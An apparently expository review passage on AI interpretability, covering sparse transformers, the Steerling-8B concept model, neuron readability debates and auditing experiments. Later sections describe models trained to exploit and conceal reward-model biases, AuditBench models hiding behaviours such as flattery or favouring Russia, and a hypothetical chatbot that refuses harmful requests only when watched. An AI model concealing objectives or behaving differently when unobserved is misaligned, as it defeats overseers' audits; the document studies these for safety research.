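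Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. He also switched parts off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their average, but he suspects averages would have been more faithful. His results show that "16 times smaller" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a search that rewards small circuits can find ones the model doesn't use. They don't overturn the quote circuit, which Gao's team checked by hand.

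In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "inside a number" or "after a verb of speaking". They tested the best rule on new text. To pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%.

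By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity helps, but the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, and most of the nonzero weights in even the best model still have no explanation.

### Routing predictions through named concepts

Concept-bottleneck models base their predictions on a list of concepts that people chose. A bird classifier might first estimate the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak, then name the species from those estimates alone. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the usual drawback, which is that the bottleneck discards useful information that the listed concepts don't capture. The problem is worse for language because no list of concepts covers everything people write about.

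Steerling-8B, which Madsen's team at the company Guide Labs released in 2026, is the largest attempt described here, with 8 billion parameters. The team built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 named concepts. The model has about three times as many unnamed concepts, which it learned for itself. Just before the model scores possible words, a concept module splits its final activations h into three parts:

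h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept adds its own direction, multiplied by its strength, to the sum. The last step from h to a word's score is linear, so the score is also a sum of contributions from the same parts. Suppose the score for "goal" is 3.5. The concept "football" might have a strength of 0.8 and raise the score by 2.5 per unit of strength, contributing 2. Unnamed concepts might contribute 1, and the remainder 0.5.

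This split is always exact, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out. The hard part is making the concepts mean what their labels say and keeping the remainder small. Training therefore combines several objectives with the usual one of predicting text:

- The model has to detect the labelled concepts. Labels cover whole passages and not single tokens, so it combines its estimates. If three tokens have a 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 chance of expressing a concept, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and training pushes this towards 1 if the passage has the label.
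- The unnamed concepts have to account for what the named ones miss, and a penalty discourages them from duplicating the named ones.
- Training randomly drops some of the remainder, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

Steerling also fills in hidden tokens, up to 64 at a time, whereas most language models write strictly from left to right. Because it was trained on text with hidden tokens, an investigator can hide a word in the prompt and measure the effect without giving the model a kind of input that was absent from its training.

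Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, including unnamed ones, account for 89% of the size of the contributions to a word's score in the final version. In the "goal" example, concepts supply 3 of the 3.5 points, or 86%, but the only named concept supplies 57%. The team tried removing the remainder, which would have raised the figure to 100%, but put it back because the model became much less capable.

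A unit's name can also be misleading. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a unit can predict its concept well and still carry other information. A "sports" unit might also encode a person's gender, and later parts of the model could use it. To discourage this, the Guide Labs team often fed the true labels into the word-scoring step early in training, in place of the model's own estimates. They had to phase this out because true labels aren't available when the model is in use.

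The module also explains only the last step. An ordinary transformer underneath determines which concepts are active, and Madsen's team say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. If Steerling wrote a lie, the module might show a concept such as "medical advice" behind the words but not the reason for lying.

The module needs far less computing than sparse weights do, since it makes up only about 4% of the model's parameters. Its effect on ability is harder to judge. The table gives average scores on standard benchmarks before and after further training to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of tests.

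| Model | Base version | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base version performs respectably given that the other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power. The gap is much wider after instruction training. To isolate the effect of the concepts, the team trained pairs of much smaller models with and without the module, and found a small penalty that didn't grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. This is the best evidence that named concepts might reduce performance only slightly, but there is no matching 8-billion-parameter model without the module to confirm it at full size. All these models are also far less capable than frontier models.

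A readable concept should also be usable to control the model's output. After the main training run, turning up a concept's direction often failed, and for about a third of the less common concepts it didn't work at any strength. Further training raised the average score from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how well a text expresses the concept with how well it reads, about the same as the 1.16 achieved by naming and describing the concept in the prompt.

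### Rewarding answers that a weaker checker can follow

A model's written output can also be legible, whether or not its internal workings are. In 2024, a team at OpenAI trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. In the prover's "helpful" role, its reward for a correct solution rose with the verifier's confidence in that solution. It also had a "sneaky" role, in which it got a higher reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, which made it less likely to rate wrong ones as correct in the next round.

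As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. So writing for a weak machine also made the solutions clearer to people. But a prover trained only to be correct got more answers right, and people found its solutions harder to check. The researchers called the difference in accuracy a legibility tax. The method is now two years old, and it relied on problems with known answers. Much of the work people want to check has no known answer. A clear solution also may not show how the model found it.

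### Steering what a model learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes keeping ordinary networks and using interpretability tools to choose what they learn from each example. A model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang, for instance, will get better at maths but also start to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split the resulting update to the model into labelled parts, so that a developer could accept the maths and refuse the slang. Deleting the "pirate" direction from the update fails, because the model learns to represent the slang in another way. The company says other methods have worked so far on fairly simple behaviours.

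Yudkowsky's objection to training against a detector applies here, since a model may learn to get past the detector and keep the behaviour. Goodfire agrees that naive versions fail this way. To reduce hallucinations, where a model states falsehoods as fact, Goodfire trained a model using rewards from a probe that read the activations of a frozen copy of the model. The model in training could change what it wrote but not how the copy represented the text. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model.

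This is a good answer to the simplest form of the worry, although it relies on the company's own account. The model could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy represents as true. Hallucinations are also easier to study than deception, because anyone can check the facts without the probe.

Amodei wants to keep interpretability as an independent test of finished models, and a tool that helped shape a model is no longer an independent test of it. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. That helps only if the two sets fail in different cases, which is doubtful when both use the same activations.

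### Whether anything but matrices would help

In 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued against the idea, implied by the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", that the matrices are the problem and that people could have built AI from something clearer. First, every generally intelligent system we know of, including every clever animal, consists of a huge number of simple connected units, while decades of work on hand-designed alternatives produced nothing comparable. Second, among systems of that kind, matrices are about the easiest to study, because they run in fixed steps and anyone can copy or read every number. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and even one connection is hard to measure. Third, most of the difficulty comes from the subject matter, because a model that predicts all human writing has to represent nearly everything people write about. 1a3orn therefore expects any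 system that predicted writing as well as GPT-4 to be just as hard to read at first.

Some replies questioned the first step, which holds that if a network contains an algorithm a person could understand, as interpretability assumes, somebody could in principle write that algorithm directly. One reader imagined ChatGPT as an enormous, well-commented program, with a chess engine for chess and a list of facts for everything else. Changing "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada" would make penguins start to appear in its poems about Canada. 1a3orn answered that something can exist in a clear form without anyone being able to find it in that form. A network of ReLU neurons is equivalent to some decision tree, a long chain of yes-or-no questions, but nobody could have found that tree without first training the network. Chess partly supports each side, since programmers wrote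 good evaluation rules by hand for decades before learned networks replaced them.

Others accepted that intelligence needs many connected units but thought builders could restrict the connections, for example by separating a model's knowledge of the world from its goals. 1a3orn agreed that this would help, up to a point. Another reader agreed that clearer alternatives were probably hopeless but doubted that most of the difficulty came from the subject matter, because networks add confusions of their own, such as superposition.

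OpenAI's sparse models provide some evidence on that last point. They learned the same kind of code as the dense models and predicted it equally well, yet their circuits were much smaller. Even allowing for Drori's criticism, some of the mess seems to come from how networks store information. But the sparse models are still made of matrices and need at least a hundred times as much compute, so 1a3orn's broader claim holds up fairly well.

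In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a different argument against the idea that there is a clearer alternative to neural networks. A textbook diagram of causes might have boxes labelled "season", "rain", "sprinkler" and "wet pavement", with arrows between them. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. If they were replaced with random strings, the model would behave identically, but nobody could tell what it was about. Working out which box stands for rain would then be the same problem as working out what a neuron stands for. Wentworth even thinks it somewhat lucky that neural networks succeeded, because at least nobody imagines they understand them.

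One reply to Wentworth is that the small model is clearer because five unlabelled boxes are easier to identify than 5,000 neurons, though neither model would be clear if both had trillions of parts. Another reply is that a person can follow how a decision tree reached its answer even without knowing what every question means, and no one can do this with a large network. Engineers also attach labels deliberately, by connecting each box to a particular measurement. Wentworth responded that variables in large human-written programs also come to represent something other than what their names suggest, and that this causes many ordinary bugs.

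Steerling's "sports" unit might also encode gender, which is a modern form of Wentworth's problem. But training can tie a label to what the model computes, and researchers can test that connection by changing the unit and watching the output. A label that passes many such tests is useful, though never certain.

### What would settle it

The argument would mostly end if somebody built an affordable legible system that matched a frontier model. Weight-sparse models are too expensive. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, a sparse one of equal ability would cost $10 billion to $100 billion at today's ratio. Steerling is affordable, but it is much weaker than frontier models and explains only the last step of its computation. A useful start would be to train an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without concepts, to show how much the labels reduce performance at that size. A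 version of Steerling a hundred times larger would show whether the reduction stays small.

To count as legible, such a system would also have to let readers predict what it does in situations that nobody used to build or label it, including ones an adversary chose. Otherwise a developer could meet the standard by adding neat labels to a model that remains as opaque as before.

How much ability a developer should be willing to give up for legibility depends on who the developer is and why it wants a legible system. A company in a close race might refuse to give up even a tenth of its model's ability, while a government could require every company to give up the same amount. A developer whose system has to win the trust of other AI systems might find that the benefits of legibility make up for the lost ability.

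## Whether single neurons have readable jobs

If people could read an ordinary network's neurons directly, they would have much less need for sparse autoencoders or for networks built to be legible. Two results from 2023 did a lot to turn researchers away from the idea that they could. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Researchers at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

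Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, has since changed his mind. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) recounts both results and argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. He thinks researchers misread the evidence for superposition by treating it as a second way of learning. They thought a network normally groups related things together, but once it runs short of neurons, it groups unrelated things because they rarely interfere with each other. On that view, the things that share a neuron are close to arbitrary, and researchers have to untangle the network before they can study it. Cammarata now believes that most of the groupings make sense.

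### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now traces both responses to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. If that is right, the neuron has one job, which is to detect that shape.

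The V-shape explanation can be tested. If it is right, a plain V should activate the neuron, and a cat's face with the V edited out should not. Without such tests, its only advantage over the old explanation is that it is more appealing, because a sceptic could reply that any two pictures have something in common.

Cammarata's second correction is easier to check. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network stored the feature this way so that later neurons could recover it, and they used this example to introduce superposition. Cammarata has now found that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, so the network can't have been using it to store the car feature. He knows of no published circuit in which later neurons do recover a feature spread across unrelated neurons.

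Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network with architectural changes that others had since devised to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. This is probably his best evidence from image models, because superposition predicts that each neuron in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things. Instead, the neurons in his smaller networks covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

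Results on other old image models are less favourable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the neurons of AlexNet, an even earlier classifier, explained it less well than its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Neurons may be the wrong unit, or AlexNet may have the kind of flaws that Cammarata blames in InceptionV1. Retraining AlexNet with the same improvements would help distinguish between these explanations.

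### How unrelated things come to share a neuron

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron grows offshoots, which grow offshoots of their own. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a sensible extension of the one before, though the combination might seem arbitrary to somebody who saw only the finished neuron.

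When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret, they too expanded during training to respond to features close to those they already detected. Tracking a neuron this way requires checkpoints from training, which outsiders rarely have, so a rival could find the same neuron much harder to understand.

A neuron still has more than one job even when we know how it acquired them. The "iy" neuron responds to two different things, and the rest of the network has to distinguish them. The explanation also needs a control, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts.

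In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis identified parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several common interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An audit of neurons should therefore include an untrained network for comparison. Finding that 90% of a trained network's neurons seem to have one job is much more impressive if the figure for the untrained network is 5% than if it is 70%.

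### Gated neurons and the audit of Qwen3-32B

The neuron in the toy spam filter had one set of input weights, and its output could never be negative. Neurons in many current language models are gated, which means that they have two sets of input weights. The usual design, called SwiGLU, computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x).

Here x is the neuron's list of input numbers, g holds the "gate" weights and u holds the "up" weights. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into values near zero. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed output direction.

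If the gate's sum g · x is 3, SiLU turns it into about 2.9, and the gate is open. If u · x is 2, the activation is then about 5.7. If u · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction. But if the gate's sum is −3, SiLU returns only −0.14, and the activation is close to zero for either value of u · x.

A gated neuron can therefore do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Researchers call the two signs its poles and describe each one separately. This avoids blending two jobs into one muddled description, but it is also a more lenient test of readability, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs can count as two readable poles.

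In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. Around 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models up to the size of Kimi K3. If the same 2–4% applied to Kimi K3's 253 million neurons, 10 to 20 million poles would remain unexplained.

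The percentages depend on how many weak activations the audit includes. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some mistakes also make neurons look less readable than they are. The audit's tool, which looked only at the preceding words, listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those places the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". In small sets that Cammarata examined more closely, considering only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons have no arbitrary mixture of jobs.

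He warns against treating any of these scores as precise. The 1.7% score from 2023 and the current 90% aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the definition of a readable neuron all changed. Running the new audit on the 2023 models would show how much of the increase comes from the models.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

A network with readable neurons could still be hard to understand if every word depended on all of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Like Kimi K3, the model sends each token to only a few of its experts. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

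If the loss had been 2, the 2.9% rise would have taken it to 2.058, and the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 2.9% rise would undo between 18% and 73% of the training. The two models are very different, so this is only a reason not to dismiss the 2.9%.

The 92.2% also leaves out the shared expert, a block that processes every token, which the researchers left unchanged. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, included it and found that the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. When all the active neurons were ranked together, 12% were enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

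The same study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary "dense" models, which have no experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5 times |
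| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Some of the increase may come from setting the allowed error at a fixed 2.9% of the loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their allowed error is smaller in absolute terms, 0.058 on a loss of 2 compared with 0.087 on a loss of 3. Even so, nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for one token, even if every neuron is clearly labeled.

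inneratom-ai also questions how selective the neurons inside experts really are. Suppose a model sends only recipes to one expert. A neuron there that responded to any noun would look like a neuron for ingredients. In two models with experts, the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens in place of the model's own router. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing.

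A narrow question needs far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They took the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, and called this difference m. They then fixed every neuron outside a circuit at its average activation and calculated

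faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing).

If the difference is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0 with everything removed, faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, so a good circuit scores close to 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfect on both. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

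Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used an MLP layer's output, which adds the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is likely because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' coordinates would change what the model does, whereas rotating the residual stream's would not.

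Arora and colleagues also reproduced Anthropic's "Dallas, Texas, Austin" example and found small groups of neurons for each step. None of these researchers works at Goodfire, which matters a little because Goodfire has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Cammarata's work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive.

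### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's job by how the network uses it. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group similar cases into "modes". Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for the vast majority of their effect. One neuron's main mode is for Colorado, for example, but it also has a rare one for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have more than one meaning.

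AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because random text is rarely close to what the neuron responds to. If the description said the Colorado neuron responded to every American state, the judge would still do well, though it would do badly if the random passages were replaced with passages about Utah.

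A high score on such a test also doesn't make rare activity easy to find. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both when the neuron fires strongly and when it doesn't. In 1,000 passages, the judge would usually catch the real case but also wrongly flag about 50 others.

In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the neuron, which made the model worse, and then substituted the predicted activations. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible restoration would have undone. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible restoration recovered 8, a score of 73% would mean recovering about 5.8. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence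 that they understood what drives the strongest activations.

These results mostly concern strong activations, above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at these activations, and that the stronger an activation is, the better a description predicts it. But a model could have an unwanted behaviour that depends on many weak activations adding up.

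The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and asks whether an explanation is any more informative than the prompt. If a user has just written "Denver, Colorado", learning that the Colorado neuron fired adds little. A description of a neuron that fired without an obvious cause in the prompt would be more valuable.

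### What neurons write, and where facts are

A neuron can respond to inputs that seem unrelated and still have one clear effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream. They used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the Gospel of John, and it makes the model more likely to produce "John". An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

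In this example, the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds its output direction in reverse. Someone who read the direction without checking the sign would get the neuron's job wrong.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata reports higher figures for neurons that have two jobs or none he understands, but both results can be true because a neuron can fire for unrelated reasons and still add a single concept. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, so researchers may not need a separate dictionary for every layer.

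Facts are harder to trace to single neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, one might expect neurons for France, capital cities and Paris. Such a fact is readable in the sense that the neurons involved have labels, even though no single neuron contains it.

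A network almost has to share neurons between facts, because giving each fact its own neuron would waste nearly all of its storage space. If each of a million facts picks one answer from a million possibilities, it takes about 20 bits to store, so a neuron with 10,000 weights, each holding one bit, would have room for 500 such facts. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MLP layer that stores F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is as efficient as information theory allows. Earlier experiments had found that language models come close to this rate. Garcia and colleagues know exactly how their layers store facts because they calculate the weights by formula, without training, but nobody yet has such a formula for a trained layer.

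Readable neurons already have some practical uses. Shone and Dunlap changed models' behaviour by adding neurons' output directions, which worked about as well as trained methods. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how.

### Superposition outside the neurons

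Both sides may be partly right. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained model that is short of space to use something like superposition in its residual stream, but not in its neurons. Compression is much more necessary in the stream, because the neurons that write to it far outnumber its dimensions. Overlapping features also interfere with one another, and overlap everywhere would create too much noise. A network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but she thinks this probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

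Linsefors also cites a result from Bushnaq and colleagues, whose method for dividing up a model's weights found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, we would expect more pieces than neurons. This is useful evidence, though it comes from one small model.

If Linsefors is right, researchers could label the neurons and still have trouble following the signals between them, and they would also have to understand attention. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need a different tool for each part of a network, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already, but he would use weight decomposition for attention and another method for the residual stream.

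### Why labels don't explain a network

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also includes three critical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. He said people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work.

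Potts's description is fair to the first claims about image models but seems too harsh now that Tigges, Arora, Shone and their colleagues have published measurements. Hilton's figure is far from 90% because the two measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main job someone can state. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that a computer can use to estimate what a network will do, and it can make very few such estimates from a list of labels.

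Each transistor in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied has a known job, which is to switch a current on or off. The chip would score 100% by Cammarata's measure, yet knowing what each transistor does doesn't explain how the chip runs a game.

Suppose a chatbot has a neuron for "this request is harmful" and another for "somebody is watching", and each outputs 1 when its condition holds. A third neuron adds the two outputs, subtracts a constant and passes the result through a ReLU, and the chatbot refuses if the final output is above zero. With a constant of 0.5, the chatbot refuses every harmful request, but with 1.5 it refuses them only when somebody is watching. An investigator could label the neurons "harm", "watching" and "refusal" in both cases and miss that the second chatbot doesn't refuse harmful requests when nobody is watching. A more careful description of the third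 neuron would include this, but only if somebody had tested that case.

The unexplained neurons are a bigger problem for explaining whole circuits than for labelling single neurons. If 3% of neurons are unexplained and scattered at random, circuits of 200 neurons will contain an average of six, and only about one such circuit in 440 will contain none.

Parts can also behave unexpectedly together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two steering vectors. Each made the model do one task, but their sum made it do a third, unrelated task. Hewitt chose the vectors to have this effect, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often it happens by itself. Still, adding up descriptions of the parts may not predict what a combination will do, especially if an adversary might have trained the model.

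Labels can still be useful. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that if neurons stand for simple concepts, researchers might work out a network's algorithm by following how those concepts combine, and that neurons without short descriptions are much harder to build into a meaningful circuit. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

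### A test that would decide the matter

Goodfire's simulation test replaces one neuron and leaves the rest of the network running normally. A decisive version would replace every neuron at once, as in the test Gao proposed for features. EleutherAI tried that test with sparse-autoencoder features and fell short at a single layer.

The judge that predicts the activations should see only the descriptions and predicted activations of earlier neurons, along with the information attention has moved between tokens. If it also saw the text, a capable judge given the description "fires when the next word is boat" could guess the next word itself, and the simulated network's performance would reflect the judge's ability. Without the text, the judge would have to predict each layer from the ones before, so the test would check the connections between neurons as well as their descriptions.

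The texts should include the unusual kinds that testingthewaters lists, and none of them should have been used to write the descriptions. Researchers should also run the test with the descriptions shuffled among the neurons, to see how well the network does when the descriptions are wrong. The best way to score the test would be Bushnaq's measure, the computing power needed to train an equally good ordinary model.

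This is feasible for a small model. The smallest Gemma 3 has about 37,000 neurons, so 1,000 tokens would require about 37 million predictions. Kimi K3 would need about 4.5 billion for the same text, even counting only the neurons it uses for each token.

If the simulated network performed as well as a model trained with, say, 80% of the original's computing power, it would be very hard to argue that neurons are the wrong units to study. If it only matched a model trained with 1%, the labels would be useful for finding things in the network but wouldn't explain it. A poor result could also come from careless descriptions, so researchers should repeat the test on the same model with sparse-autoencoder features, putting the same effort into describing them. If the features did much better, neurons would be the wrong units. If both failed, the descriptions or the whole approach might be at fault.

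## Whether access to the inside finds what testing misses

Looking inside a network can help an auditor who can't explain all of it, if it reveals even one problem that talking to the model would have missed. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that white-box access gives auditors a clear advantage, because it includes everything that black-box access offers. An auditor with the weights can still run test questions and try to provoke harmful answers by hand. They can also calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a harmful answer, alter the model's activations, or retrain it to see whether a dormant ability appears.

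Google had taken the opposite position while lobbying the European Union in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box audits more carefully, because they show how a system behaves. A strange activation, by contrast, may never affect anything a user sees. But a black-box audit covers only the inputs that somebody tries, and its results are misleading if the model behaves differently when tested.

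The argument from inclusion would be conclusive for an auditor with unlimited time and perfect judgement, who could ignore an unhelpful tool. Real auditors have deadlines, and a misleading reading can waste days of their time. Finding out whether the extra access helps them requires experiments, preferably blind ones in which the auditors don't know what is wrong with the model.

### A hidden objective and four teams

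Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game that used the chocolate-loving version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which other researchers later used to test natural language autoencoders. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit and conceal 47 reward-model biases. The model also exploited five biases it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

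Four teams investigated the model, with varying access to it and its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team was told about one of the odd habits and had to explain its cause and list the other habits that had the same cause. Three teams succeeded. They found the few training documents that described the biases, and could then take the list from those documents or ask the model for it. The fourth team, the only one without any training data, failed.

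The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active sparse-autoencoder features until it found one for reward-model biases. The training texts that most strongly activated this feature led the team to the documents. Anthropic found the documents just as well without using the model's activations, by entering the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning.

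The features worked better when the investigation started from the odd behaviour itself. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes. The features active while the model writes that recipe include some for reward-model biases, and Anthropic showed, by switching these on and off, that they were one reason the model added chocolate. A search can find a suspicious document but can't show that it affects the model's behaviour.

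The training data seems to have contributed more to these wins than the weights did. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and real flaws may not trace back to a handful of documents. Natural language autoencoders later succeeded without the data, which shows that the model's internals held enough information to solve the case, at least for a tool that could extract it.

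### AuditBench

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI agent, which starts every audit afresh, to investigate 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

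Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. At this stage, they report, the document-trained models admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. They then trained the models to conceal the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. The milder method used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one added answers that did, as examples of what to avoid. Using every combination of these methods for each behaviour produced 56 models.

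The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and, in 12 of the 13 configurations, had one additional tool. At the end of each audit it named ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if another AI judged at least one of them correct. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model in each configuration.

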